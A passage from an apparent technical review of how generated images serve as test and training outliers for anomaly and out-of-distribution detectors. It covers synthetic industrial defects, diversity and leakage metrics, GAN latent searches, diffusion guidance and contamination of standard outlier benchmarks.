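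Hu and colleagues chose IS because the main alternatives can give good scores to copies of the training images. One of them, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), measures how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. *One-to-More* (2026) still prefers KID for small datasets because its estimate is unbiased. But Duan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of a GAN mostly reproduces its training images, and it still had a better KID than DFMGAN (16.3 against 21.9, in thousandths) when they trained on only five hazelnuts with holes.

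The usual diversity score is the intra-cluster LPIPS distance, or IC-LPIPS. LPIPS compares two images by the features that a trained network extracts from them, and is 0 for identical images. To compute IC-LPIPS, Duan and colleagues:

1. generate 1,000 images;
2. assign each one to the training image it most resembles;
3. average the LPIPS distance over all pairs assigned to the same training image;
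4. average the results over the training images.

A generator that only copies scores 0, even if its training images differ greatly from each other.

The table shows averages for MVTec AD. The last column uses Dai and colleagues' version of the score, which covers only the defective regions.

| Method | What it takes from sound products | IS | IC-LPIPS | IC-LPIPS, defects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
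| DFMGAN | A GAN trained on them | 1.72 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| AnomalyDiffusion | A real photograph for each sample | 1.80 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| SeaS | Training images and a starting photograph | 1.88 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| DualAnoDiff | Nothing | 1.93 | 0.38 | not reported |

Small differences in these scores mean little. Jin and colleagues report an IC-LPIPS of 0.43 for DualAnoDiff's bottle images, but *GroundingAnomaly* (2026), which presents a newer diffusion method, reports 0.36 for DualAnoDiff on bottles.

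### How much of the diversity is in the defects

AnomalyDiffusion's whole images are more diverse than DFMGAN's, but its defects are slightly less diverse. Dai and colleagues found the same order for defects on a second dataset, MVTec 3D AD, where DFMGAN scored 0.08 and AnomalyDiffusion 0.07. So a method can score high on whole-image diversity without generating especially varied defects.

Crop&Paste, an older method, cuts a defect out of one photograph and pastes it onto a sound product. With 300 sound hazelnuts and 6 cracks, it produces 1,800 images that contain only 6 different cracks. When Duan and colleagues gave it a single hazelnut with a hole, its output scored 0.216 on IC-LPIPS, a measure of diversity, although every image contained the same hole. DFMGAN scored 0.255 with one example and 0.239 with all 18, so by this measure more real defects made its output slightly less diverse.

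The score itself is probably part of the cause. With one training image, all 1,000 generated images belong to the same group, so the score compares every pair. With 18 training images, it compares only images that resemble the same training image, and these tend to be more alike.

Varied products are still useful to an evaluator, because a detector may detect a crack on a pale hazelnut and miss the same crack on a dark one. A generator trained on undamaged hazelnuts can supply images to test this. The defects themselves must also vary to test whether the detector misses other kinds of crack. GANs and VAEs trained on 10 to 20 combinations of features mostly repeated them, so a generator trained on a handful of cracks may not produce much variety in the cracks.

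Building outliers from images of sound products also leaves most of each image normal, so a detector has to respond to a small region. This makes the test harder, and closer to what a factory needs, than using house numbers as outliers to CIFAR-10 photographs, where the whole image differs. But if the generator makes the defect too faint or leaves it out, the image is an inlier.

### Generated defects as training data

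Most researchers judge their generated defects by training another model on them. They typically train the generator on a third of the real defects, generate 1,000 images per defect type, train a model on those, and test it on the remaining two thirds of the real defects.

Duan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell four types of hazelnut defect apart, using images from DFMGAN, a generator trained on five or six real examples of each type. In three random splits of the data, the classifier's accuracy on 48 held-out hazelnuts was between 81% and 83%, compared with between 71% and 73% for the best alternative generator. The difference was only four to six hazelnuts per split, but DFMGAN did better in all three.

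Hu and colleagues used the generated images to train a U-Net, a network that marks defective pixels, for every product in MVTec AD. On held-out real defects, average precision, which summarises the precision–recall curve, was 0.627 with DFMGAN's images and 0.814 with AnomalyDiffusion's. Jin and colleagues raised it to 0.845 with DualAnoDiff. On the simpler task of detecting whether an image contains a defect, AnomalyDiffusion's images remained slightly better than DualAnoDiff's (0.997 against 0.989).

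Dai and colleagues set a harder task, in which one network had to handle all the products. Averaged over three network designs, average precision was 0.615 with DFMGAN's images, 0.681 with AnomalyDiffusion's and 0.736 with SeaS's. Training on sound products helped SeaS. Without it, SeaS's IS fell from 1.88 to 1.67 and one of the networks became less accurate.

Images can be good training data without looking like real defects. DRAEM, an older detector, trains on images of defect-free products with unrelated textures pasted onto them, yet Dai and colleagues measured its AUROC on real defects as 0.980. However, a test made with the same crude textures could be too easy to show which detector is best at finding real defects.

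### Generated defects as test data

Anyone testing with generated defects needs to know whether detectors that do well on them also do well on real defects. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) examines this for developers who have no real defects. Fung, Qiu and colleagues made synthetic defects from sound images, either by copying a patch of the image to a different place or by blending two sound images inside a diffusion model. They generated 100 such images per product, measured the AUROC of ten detectors on them, and chose the detector with the highest.

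The method worked fairly well when the inliers were one species of bird and the outliers were the others. Tests with blended images identified the best of the ten detectors for 109 of 200 species. On MVTec AD, though, tests with each kind of synthetic image identified the best detector for only 2 of 15 products, and choosing at random would average 1.5. The chosen detectors had a mean AUROC of 0.706 with blended images and 0.717 with copied patches. Always choosing the largest network, which requires no synthetic test, gave a higher mean of 0.733.

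Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026) knew of no other study that had tried this when they wrote *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity*, and their results are more encouraging. In their method, a language model searches the literature for a product's common defects and writes editing instructions at four levels of severity. An image-editing model applies these instructions to photographs of defect-free products. The method then restores everything outside the edited region and discards edits that don't follow the instructions.

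They used the images to choose between versions of PatchCore, a detector that compares parts of an image with stored parts of sound products. They measured regret, which is the AUROC of the best version for a product minus that of the chosen one, both on real test data. Always using the version that was best overall gave an average regret of 0.029. Using the mildest synthetic defects to choose a version for each product reduced it to 0.016, even though the best overall version had been identified with the real test data.

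Severe generated defects were less useful, with a regret of 0.025, probably because every version can detect them. Pröll and colleagues needed real defects to discover that the mildest generated ones worked best, so a factory without real defects could not have found this out. But using all four severity levels together gave a regret of 0.017, so the improvement hardly depends on knowing which level is best.

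The realism of the defects also mattered. In a smaller comparison, regret was 0.038 for the best overall version, 0.027 with DRAEM's pasted textures, and 0.010 with the edited images. This may partly explain why Fung and colleagues had less success with simpler images, although the two studies also chose between different detectors.

The edited images did not help in choosing a detector to locate defects. The versions chosen with them scored 0.866 on a measure of overlap between predicted and real defects, below the 0.877 of the best overall version. Pröll and colleagues think this is because the edited regions were larger and more continuous than real defects.

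They also checked for artefacts, which the GAN experiments of Yoon and colleagues did not. For water turbines, they generated defect-free images as well as defective ones. The AUROC for telling generated defect-free images from real ones was 0.583, close to chance, so the detectors were responding to more than traces of the generator. The detectors' AUROC on the synthetic defects was 0.980, but there were no suitable photographs of real defects for comparison.

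A low regret means that the synthetic defects help to choose a detector, but the detector's AUROC on them may still differ from its AUROC on real defects. Setting a threshold with synthetic defects is more demanding, because it depends on the scores themselves and not just their order. Suppose sound products score below 3, synthetic defects about 8 and real defects about 4. A threshold of 5.5 separates the first two groups perfectly but misses every real defect, even though the detector's AUROC is 1 on both kinds of defect. *FLASH* (2026) describes checking for this by setting one threshold with synthetic defects and another with real ones, then comparing their results on the same real test set.

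### Defects that the generator doesn't cover

A synthetic test can also omit a whole type of defect. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review, lists missing parts, soldering failures and assembly errors among the causes of real defects, and warns that synthetic defects may teach a detector shortcuts that don't work on these. *ISP-AD* (2025), which presents a dataset, reports that one type of printing defect could not be synthesised. Adding nine real defects of the larger, area-covering kind to the training data raised the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) from 0.70 to 0.91. A test with only the dataset's synthetic defects could have missed this weakness in the detector.

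Results on a benchmark may not apply to a particular factory either. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) trained detectors with synthetic defects and tested them on real defects in the crates that factories use to move parts. A supervised classifier had an AUROC of only 0.65, while three unsupervised methods had between 0.87 and 0.90. Results on benchmark datasets did not carry over to the crates, possibly because the synthetic crate defects differed more from the real ones. The study used synthetic defects for training rather than testing, but it is still a reason not to assume that the success of Pröll and colleagues on MVTec AD would be repeated elsewhere.

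None of the generators in these selection studies was trained on a product's real defects. There is apparently no similar evidence for DFMGAN, AnomalyDiffusion, SeaS or DualAnoDiff, although the usual division of MVTec AD would make it easy to obtain. Researchers could train one of these generators on a third of the defects, rank several detectors on its output, and compare that ranking with the one on the remaining real defects. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of drone images, sets out suitable rules for such a comparison, including a ban on adjusting detectors between the synthetic and real tests. The ranking on real defects would itself be uncertain because it would depend on few images, such as about 12 of each defect type for hazelnuts.

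## Other ways of generating test outliers

Developers can also generate test outliers by training a generator on inliers while pushing its outputs away from them, or by steering a general-purpose diffusion model with a classifier. These methods need few or no known outliers, but they rely on a classifier to judge what counts as an outlier, which limits the failures that a test can reveal.

### Searching a GAN for a chosen mistake

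The method most similar to EvG comes from security research. In *Fooling machine learning models*, Hu and Pang (2025) train GANs on known outliers and search the GANs' latent codes, but with a different goal. They look for an image that a classifier assigns to a class chosen in advance, such as a face that it labels as an airplane. They propose the method as a supplementary robustness test.

One StyleGAN was trained on 70,000 photographs of human faces and another on about 352,000 cartoon faces. The classifiers being tested were trained on either CIFAR-10 or images of 43 types of German traffic sign. Neither dataset has a class for faces, so the generated images are far from the inliers.

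The search starts from a random code z and changes it to reduce

−ln p_t(g(z)),

where p_t is the classifier's probability for the target class. This is 0 when the classifier is certain of the target and 0.69 when it gives the target a probability of 50%. Hu and Pang ran white-box tests, in which the search could use the classifier's internal workings, and black-box tests, in which it saw only the outputs.

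Without a detector, the search succeeded in 97% to 100% of white-box attempts and 62% to 97% of black-box attempts, depending on the classifier and the GAN. An undefended classifier has to give every face some label, so these results show only that a tester can usually choose the label. In the more relevant tests, which include a detector, an attempt succeeds only if the detector accepts the image and the classifier assigns it to the target class. The detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers.

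The table shows success rates for one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Detector | Human faces, white-box | Human faces, black-box | Cartoon faces, white-box | Cartoon faces, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 96% | 45% | 87% | 59% |
| OE | 44% | 35% | 13% | 63% |
| ATOM | 86% | 23% | 56% | 34% |

ODIN accepted 55% of ordinary outliers, OE 0.11% and ATOM 0.014%, so the search found failures that were very rare for OE and ATOM in the standard test. That test was probably easy for them, though, because both had trained on extra outliers from ImageNet, and the test outliers seem to come from ImageNet too. All the reported rates are multiples of 1 in 50,000, and ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images.

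A failed search is weak evidence that a detector is safe, because success depends on how the search is done. In the table, the white-box search against OE with cartoon faces succeeded in 13% of attempts and the black-box search in 63%. The white-box search has more information and should not do worse, so it evidently got stuck. In a further test with human faces, a different optimisation method raised white-box success from 27% to 49% against OE and from 86% to 99% against ATOM. The objective that the search minimised mattered even more, with success against ATOM ranging from 16% to 93%. An evaluator who tried only the least effective objective would have thought ATOM fairly robust.

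The traffic-sign results support this. Black-box searches against ATOM succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, but white-box searches succeeded in 55% to 63%, so there were failures that the black-box searches rarely found.

To check whether faces gave them an unfair advantage, Hu and Pang also repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a GAN trained on photographs of churches, from a dataset that the detectors' developers had used for testing. White-box success was 81% against ODIN, 27% against OE and 50% against ATOM. Each figure comes from only 100 attempts, ten per class, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

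The GAN search did better than small pixel changes when the target class was hard to reach. On an undefended traffic-sign classifier, four established black-box attacks that altered real faces by up to 8/255 per pixel value reached the target class in at most 27% of attempts, while the GAN search reached it in 89% to 92%. A generator can change the whole face, so the search has many more ways to produce whatever the classifier associates with a sign.

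To use this method, an evaluator needs access to the classifier's outputs and either a large collection of outliers or a GAN already trained on one, but no inliers. The generated outliers are only as close to the inliers as the collection is, so a generator of faces cannot be used to test whether a CIFAR-10 detector would reject a wolf or a bus. Unlike EvG's MinRank, the success rate doesn't measure how severe a failure is. Hu and Pang do not report how many of the successful images still looked like faces, which matters because EvG's search sometimes ended at noise.

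### Outliers at the edge of the inliers

Wolves and buses are hard for a CIFAR-10 detector to identify as outliers because they resemble its inliers. A GAN trained on the inliers can generate similarly hard outliers if it is also trained to produce samples near the edge of their distribution. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee et al., 2017) introduced this approach to train better detectors, and most later work has the same purpose.

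They argue that outliers close to the inliers are the most useful for training, and illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. They trained a classifier to be unsure about 100 outliers scattered over a square spanning −50 to 50 on each axis, but it remained overconfident in areas around the inliers. When they drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, spanning −20 to 20, the classifier became unsure everywhere except at the inliers.

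Their GAN has the usual discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is a real inlier. The generator g minimises the average over latent codes of

ln(1 − D(g(z))) + β KL(U ‖ P(y|g(z))),

where P(y|g(z)) is a classifier's prediction for the generated image, U gives every class the same probability, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 when the classifier has no preference among the classes. With ten classes, it is about 1.85 when the classifier gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. The discriminator's term keeps the images close to the inliers, while the other term pushes them to where the classifier is unsure. The best compromise should be the low-density boundary of the inliers. Lee and colleagues train the classifier at the same time, and teach it to be unsure about the generated images.

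With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and photographs of scenes as the outliers, this reduced FPR95, the share of outliers accepted, from 86.0% to 60.9%. Training on real house numbers instead raised it to 89.5%, so generated images near the inliers were more useful than a large collection of real outliers of the wrong kind. The method still used some known outliers, because Lee and colleagues chose settings such as β using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, and reported the best test result.

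They also showed that the GAN could trace the boundary of two clusters of points. But the classifier that guided it had already trained on outliers from around the clusters, so it already had the information the GAN was supposed to find. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues repeated the experiment without this help in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019). Their inliers lay on two opposite parts of a sphere's surface in three dimensions. After much tuning, the GAN produced points close to the inliers, but they covered only part of the boundary. The extra term rewards each point for lying where the classifier is unsure, but does not require the points to spread out.

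Images have far more dimensions, which makes the boundary much harder to cover. Vernekar and colleagues give a way to estimate the difficulty for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. They model the digits with a variational autoencoder that encodes each image as 8 numbers. At any digit, 8 independent directions lead to similar digits, and the other 776 lead away from the surface where the model places digits. Taking one step each way along these 776 directions from each of the 60,000 training images would give about 93 million outliers, and this still leaves out every step that combines two directions.

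Vernekar and colleagues instead take random steps off the surface, which mostly change the background of the image. They also decode codes from the edge of each class, which they define as an ellipsoid that encloses 95% of that class's training codes. Some of the decoded images may be unusual inliers. They then train a classifier with an additional class for outliers.

With pictures of clothing as inliers and digits as outliers, FPR95 was 4.1%, compared with 87.4% for Lee and colleagues' method. Better coverage may not fully explain the difference, because the two methods also train the classifier differently. The advantage disappeared in one of the hardest tests, where the digits 0 to 4 were inliers and 5 to 9 were outliers (23.0% compared with 21.9%). The researchers tested only small greyscale images.

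Both methods require labelled inliers and produce outliers close to them, so neither can supply distant outliers such as faces for a CIFAR-10 detector. Incomplete coverage can be tolerable in training if the classifier generalises from its training outliers, but in a test the evaluator could miss failures along the uncovered part of the boundary.

### Near-outliers and shifted images

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues use GANs trained on inliers to create test data. They distinguish between how an image looks and what it shows. A near-outlier looks like the inliers but belongs to none of their classes. A shifted image looks different from the inliers but still shows one of their classes, such as a drawing of a cat when the inliers are photographs of cats. A far outlier differs in both respects, but they do not generate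 any of these.

For appearance, they use LPIPS, the same distance that researchers use to score the diversity of generated defects. For content, they use several classifiers trained separately on the inliers and calculate the mutual information,

MI(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose that one of two classifiers is certain an image shows a cat and the other is certain it shows a dog. Each prediction has an entropy of 0, but their average is 50% cat and 50% dog, with an entropy of 0.69, so MI is 0.69. If both are certain of a cat, MI is 0. It is also 0 if both give 50% to each, because then they agree that they're unsure.

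To make near-outliers, Mukhoti and colleagues add two terms to the generator's usual loss:

λ_p LPIPS(x, g(z)) − λ_s MI(g(z)).

The generator is trained to produce images that resemble a training image x but that the classifiers disagree about. The researchers trained GANs with several values of λ_s, combined their outputs, and kept only images with an MI in a fixed range (0.4 to 0.8 for ImageNet). They chose the lower limit to minimise overlap with held-out inliers, and the upper limit to exclude images too unlike the inliers.

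For shifted images, they train a network to change real images, and they reverse both signs, so the network does best when the new image looks different from the original but the classifiers agree about it.

The researchers used a new set of classifiers to check on CIFAR-10 that shifted images and near-outliers differed. The classifiers assigned most shifted images to their original class, but assigned most near-outliers to a different class from the one they were generated for. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a generator meant to produce a cat could produce a realistic dog, and the prediction would count as wrong even though the image is an inlier. The near-outliers were as close to CIFAR-10 in appearance as intended. By FID, which compares the features of two image collections, they were slightly closer to it than CIFAR-100 was and much closer than SVHN.

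The main test used six networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC for three of the 32 combinations of network and detector. The ensemble detector uses the entropy of the average prediction of five networks.

| Network and detector | Textures | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Species | Generated near-outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, ensemble | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.958 | 0.773 | 0.886 |
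| ViT-B/16, highest class probability | 0.902 | 0.908 | 0.821 | 0.598 | 0.757 |
| ResNet-50, ensemble | 0.683 | 0.674 | 0.625 | 0.598 | 0.601 |

The generated images were harder to detect than most of the borrowed datasets, but Species, a collection of real photographs of living things, was even harder for all 32 combinations. Mukhoti and colleagues claim that their images were harder than every other dataset, but in their own results ImageNet-O was slightly harder for five combinations, all with convolutional networks.

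They also report that detectors that do well on generated images do well on borrowed datasets, and suggest that an evaluator may therefore not need a separate outlier dataset. Within each of the six networks, the detectors rank in exactly the same order on all five outlier sets. But any one of the borrowed datasets would have produced the same ranking, so this was an easy test for the generated images to pass. Tajwar and colleagues provide a harder case, because they found that no detector was best on all their pairs of datasets. Testing on generated images would be more convincing if it could predict which detector does best on which kind of outlier.

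Selecting images this way also leaves out some important failures. If all the classifiers used for filtering confidently assign an outlier to the same inlier class, its MI is close to 0 and the filter removes it. A detector based on similar networks would probably make the same mistake, and the test would miss it. EvG can find such images because it doesn't rely on disagreement between classifiers to identify a house number as an outlier.

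Another limitation is the lack of realism. The ImageNet near-outliers contain patches typical of one class in an odd arrangement, and are unrecognisable as objects. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that a useful outlier doesn't have to show a real object. That may be true for comparing detectors, but a real photo is much more likely to show an unfamiliar animal than oddly arranged parts of a dog. The method has no direct way to produce a coherent object from a new class.

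### Calibration on shifted images

A detector may be right to accept a shifted image of a cat, since a classifier could still label it correctly. For these images, Mukhoti and colleagues therefore measure the expected calibration error, which compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy. They group predictions with similar confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. If the average confidence is 90% but only 65% of the predictions are correct, the gap is 25 percentage points. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each group.

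Four vision transformers had errors of 2% to 4% on ordinary ImageNet images and 23% to 29% on the generated shifted images. Each had a lower error on every established set of shifted images, including sketches and photographs with heavy artificial corruption, than on the generated ones. The transformers were also consistently overconfident on the generated images.

Mukhoti and colleagues point out that their loss encourages this overconfidence, because it rewards changes that move an image's features away from the original while leaving the classifiers confident. Some of the overconfidence may have a less interesting cause, which is that a change can alter the image's class. If a recognisable dog becomes something that looks like a cat, a confident prediction of "cat" counts as an error. Low MI doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the classifiers agree, not that they predict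 the original class. The researchers checked that images kept their original class for CIFAR-10, but apparently didn't check this for ImageNet.

### Steering a diffusion model away from inliers

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, return to Lee and colleagues' original purpose of training a detector with generated outliers. (Their method is unrelated to the detector called GOOD in the EvG comparison.) They use a classifier trained on the inliers to steer Stable Diffusion, a widely available text-to-image model, so they don't train a generator.

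Generation starts from noise and a prompt for an inlier class, such as a hen. At each step of noise removal, the method estimates the finished image, runs the classifier on it, calculates how to change the image to make it more of an outlier, and applies that change. Gao and colleagues use two measures of how much of an outlier an image is.

Their image-level guidance uses the free energy,

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)),

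where fₖ(x) is the classifier's raw output for class k, before conversion to a probability. With three classes and outputs of 10, 0 and 0, the energy is about −10. With outputs of 1, 1 and 1, it is about −2.1. High energy means that no class has a strong output, and the guidance pushes the image in that direction. Gao and colleagues interpret high energy as low density, but this is a density that they derive from the classifier, and standard training doesn't make it match p_in.

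Feature-level guidance uses the classifier's internal features, with each image's feature vector scaled to length 1. It increases the distance between the generated image's features and those of its k-th nearest training image, which moves the generated image to a region with few training images.

Stronger guidance moves an outlier farther from the inliers. With weak guidance, the result may still be an ordinary hen. Moderate guidance produces images that still resemble hens but have distorted combs, feathers or claws. Strong guidance changes the style and content of images so much that any detector would flag them. Gao and colleagues mix strengths, with 12,500 images from image-level guidance and 10,500 from feature-level guidance. Each guided image takes about 5.7 times as long to generate as an unguided one, but they use far fewer images than earlier methods, which typically needed more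 than 100,000.

They then trained the classifier further to separate these images from the inliers, which were 100 classes from ImageNet. The average FPR95 over four outlier datasets fell from 48.7% to 17.7%, while accuracy on the inliers fell by only half a percentage point.

Only part of this improvement comes from the generated outliers; the rest comes from a new score that combines energy with feature distance. With the same outliers and an ordinary energy score, FPR95 was 30.8%. BOOD, an earlier diffusion method with a comparable detection step, had an FPR95 of 35.4%, so the advantage of the generated images themselves is closer to 5 percentage points than to 18. Using both kinds of guidance instead of one made little difference, since image-level guidance alone gave 32.2% and feature-level guidance alone gave 32.9%.

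The new score is also difficult to use when inputs arrive one at a time. It sets the balance between energy and feature distance by comparing the feature distances of the whole test set with those of held-out inliers, so each input's score depends on the other inputs in the test set.

GOOD needs a trained classifier, its training images and their class names, and a diffusion model trained on a wide variety of images. It cannot reach outliers that the diffusion model rarely produces. Gao and colleagues say this is why methods based on generated images do poorly on textures. GOOD accepted 19.5% of texture images, while a detector that used only distance to the nearest training features, and no generated outliers, accepted 12.9%.

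Gao and colleagues do not propose their images as a benchmark, and using them unchanged as one would favour an energy-based detector. The guidance pushes images towards high energy, which is what such a detector flags, so the test would contain few of its confident mistakes. Reversing the guidance to look for images that the detector accepts, as EvG does, wouldn't help, because the prompt specifies a hen and the lower-energy images would probably be ordinary hens.

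### Benchmarks from 2026

Researchers still use sources of test outliers other than learned generators. Pröll and colleagues generated defects in 2026 as test data for choosing a detector for a particular product, whereas two general benchmarks from the same year obtain their outliers in other ways.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander controlled by a trained program. It introduces nine kinds of anomaly, such as delayed observations, a stuck actuator and changes to the lander's dynamics. Corrupted observations were easy to detect, while delays and some changes to the dynamics were harder to interpret. With this approach, the evaluator controls exactly what goes wrong, but the test covers only faults that someone thought to include.

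*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) takes its outliers from ImageNet's own validation set, where some labelled images show none of the 1,000 classes. Experts, helped by AI models and reverse image search, compared each candidate with all the visually similar classes and kept 655 images. No combination of classifier and detector had an FPR95 below 51%, so real photographs can be very difficult for current detectors even when no generator or search produced them.

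A collection of 655 images is small, and enlarging it is expensive because experts must check the images carefully. The images also do not clearly meet the definition of an outlier as something that the training distribution could not have produced. Their content makes them outliers, but they came from the same collection process as ImageNet's other images, and ImageNet's training set probably contains similar mistakes.

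## When generated outliers are really in-distribution

If a set of test outliers contains an inlier, the test counts a detector's correct decision to accept it as an error. This can happen with any outlier set, including sets of real photographs. The problem is harder to control with a generator, because an evaluator who widens the latent domain to get more varied outliers usually can't tell which of the added codes decode to inliers.

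### Diversity and leakage

The linear decoder that turns a code into (z₁, z₂, 1) shows the trade-off if we define the inliers as all inputs within 0.5 of (0, 0, 1). The known outliers have the codes (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The triangle between them is about 1.41 from the code (0, 0) at its closest point, so it contains no codes that decode to inliers. The box [0, 2] × [0, 2] has twice the area, but it contains a quarter of the disc of codes that decode to inliers. That quarter has an area of π × 0.5² / 4 ≈ 0.196, or 4.9% of the box.

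The table compares these two domains with three others. Leakage here is the share of uniformly drawn codes that decode to inliers.

| Latent domain | Area | Inlier leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle between the known codes | 2 | 0% |
| Box from 0 to 2, without the corner where z₁ + z₂ < 0.71 | 3.75 | 0% |
| Box from 0 to 2 | 4 | 4.9% |
| Box from −1 to 2 | 9 | 8.7% |
| Box from −3 to 5 | 64 | 1.2% |

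An evaluator who knew which corner to cut off could nearly double the triangle's area without any leakage, but training on known outliers doesn't reveal which corner that is. The largest box has less leakage than the two smaller ones because most of it lies far beyond the inliers. It still contains the whole disc, so a search of the box could reach every inlier the decoder can produce.

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical example that shows why an evaluator might accept some risk of leakage. The inliers form a tight cluster, and the outliers form another cluster at a fixed distance α from it, in an unknown direction. A detector trained with outliers from one direction learns a straight boundary and accepts any outliers on the opposite side. In the worst case, it is wrong half the time on an equal mixture of inliers and outliers. If the training outliers surround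 the inliers, the boundary becomes a sphere of radius α/2 and the error falls to zero. The example concerns training, but it also applies to testing, because test outliers from a single direction could give the detector with the straight boundary a perfect score.

Outliers close to the inliers are the riskiest to generate. Suppose the inliers follow a standard normal distribution and the generated outliers follow the same distribution shifted by a. The best possible AUROC is then Φ(a/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is 0.998 when a is 4, 0.921 when a is 2, and 0.760 when a is 1. So if AUROC falls as the generated outliers get closer to the inliers, an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the detector is weak or the two groups overlap.

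### The effect on average scores

Let c be the leakage and A the detector's AUROC on genuine outliers. If leaked inliers score like ordinary ones, each outscores a random inlier half the time, so the measured value is

(1 − c)A + c/2.

With 10% leakage, an AUROC of 0.99 becomes 0.941. FPR95, the share of outliers that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of inliers, suffers more. If its true value is F, the measured value is

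(1 − c)F + 0.95c,

so 10% leakage turns 2% into 11.3%. Most of the recorded errors are then correct decisions.

Leakage of this kind shrinks every AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so it makes good detectors harder to tell apart but can't change their order. The order can change if detectors score the leaked inliers differently. Suppose 20% of a test set is leaked inliers, and detectors P and Q have AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.93 on the genuine outliers. P scores the leaked images like any other inliers, so they outscore random inliers only half the time. Q gives them higher scores, and they outscore random inliers 80% of the time. P's measured AUROC is 0.860 and Q's is 0.904, so Q ranks above P, even though P is better on genuine outliers, because Q mistakes more of the leaked inliers for outliers.

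### Inliers in standard outlier sets

There is good evidence that leakage is common even when people choose the outliers. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the main outlier sets used with ImageNet detectors. They counted an image as an inlier if it showed an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases. The share of inliers was 59.5% in Places (scenes), 57.0% in Species, 25.6% in Textures and 20.2% in ImageNet-O. Only OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a selection of plant photographs from iNaturalist (2.5%) had less than 5%.

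Some of these inliers came from whole classes that overlap with ImageNet's. For example, Places has a hayfield class and ImageNet has a hay class. Others were individual images in classes that seem safe, such as a photograph of the sky that shows a plane, or a striped texture that is actually a zebra. A generator trained on such a set would learn to produce both kinds. One trained on Places would probably produce more inliers than outliers for an ImageNet detector, even if the evaluator stayed very close to the training codes.

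Bitterwolf and colleagues then measured a vision transformer's FPR95 before and after removing the inliers. For the highest-class-probability method, it fell by 25.6 points on Species and 19.6 on Places. For the Mahalanobis method, it fell by 33.2 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis method improved more on all four datasets in the comparison, so the contamination had made its advantage look smaller than it was. With one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images that contained ImageNet objects.

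They also give examples of a stronger classifier losing to a weaker one for the same reason that P lost to Q. In a photograph of a desert road, the transformer confidently recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as an error. ResNet-50, an older network, didn't recognise anything with confidence, so the test counted it as correctly rejecting the image. These examples are single images, and in the comparison of the two methods, the gaps widened after cleaning but the ranking did not reverse.

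Mukhoti and colleagues found that Species was harder to detect than their generated near-outliers for every combination of network and detector. If 57% of Species is inliers, much of that difficulty may come from the contamination. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.715 on such a set if the inliers in it scored like ordinary inliers.

Their strongest detector had an AUROC of 0.773 on Species and 0.992 on Textures, above the limit of 0.872 that the same calculation gives for Textures. Unless they used cleaner copies of these sets, the leaked images did not score like ordinary inliers. To reach 0.992, the detector must have ranked the leaked Textures images above random inliers at least 97% of the time. Many of them are probably close-ups or partial views that the classifier doesn't recognise. The AUROC formula is therefore a guide to the size of the problem, but an evaluator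 can't use it to correct a score without also measuring how the leaked images score.

Whether all of these images are inliers depends on the definition. One disputed photograph shows a flying fox, which isn't an ImageNet class, but there are oranges in the background, and orange is a class. Judged by its main subject, the photograph is an outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a stricter rule that counts it as an inlier, because it is reasonable for a detector that recognises the oranges to accept the image.

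### Why a search makes leakage worse

A leakage of 0.1% hardly affects a random sample. It lowers a perfect detector's AUROC from 1 to 0.9995. But an evaluator who keeps only the lowest-scoring of 2,000 independent images will find at least one inlier in 86% of batches, and a perfect detector always gives the inlier the lowest score. In those batches the chosen image outscores a random inlier at most half the time, so AUROC can be at most

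0.135 × 1 + 0.865 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57.

The actual figure is lower, about 0.43, because some batches contain several inliers and the search picks the lowest-scoring one. So a perfect detector would appear to do worse than chance because one generated image in a thousand was an inlier.

MinRank, the number of test inliers that score below the worst outlier, is even more fragile. Each run of EvG, the GAN search by Yoon and colleagues, examines two million images. With 0.1% leakage, about 2,000 of them would be inliers, and the lowest-scoring would have an average rank of about 5 out of 10,000, whereas a perfect detector should have 10,000. Even if only one image in a million were an inlier, a perfect detector's MinRank would average about 4,300. (These figures treat the images as independent draws. A chain that moves towards low scores would find the inliers faster.)

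An experiment with classifiers suggests that real searches do end this way. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) studied five tools that look for a classifier's mistakes. Each tool starts with an image whose class it knows, changes the image until the classifier's prediction changes, and reports an error. One of them, Sinvad, changes the latent code of a generative model. The researchers ran the tools on images of the digit five and asked people which digit the results showed.

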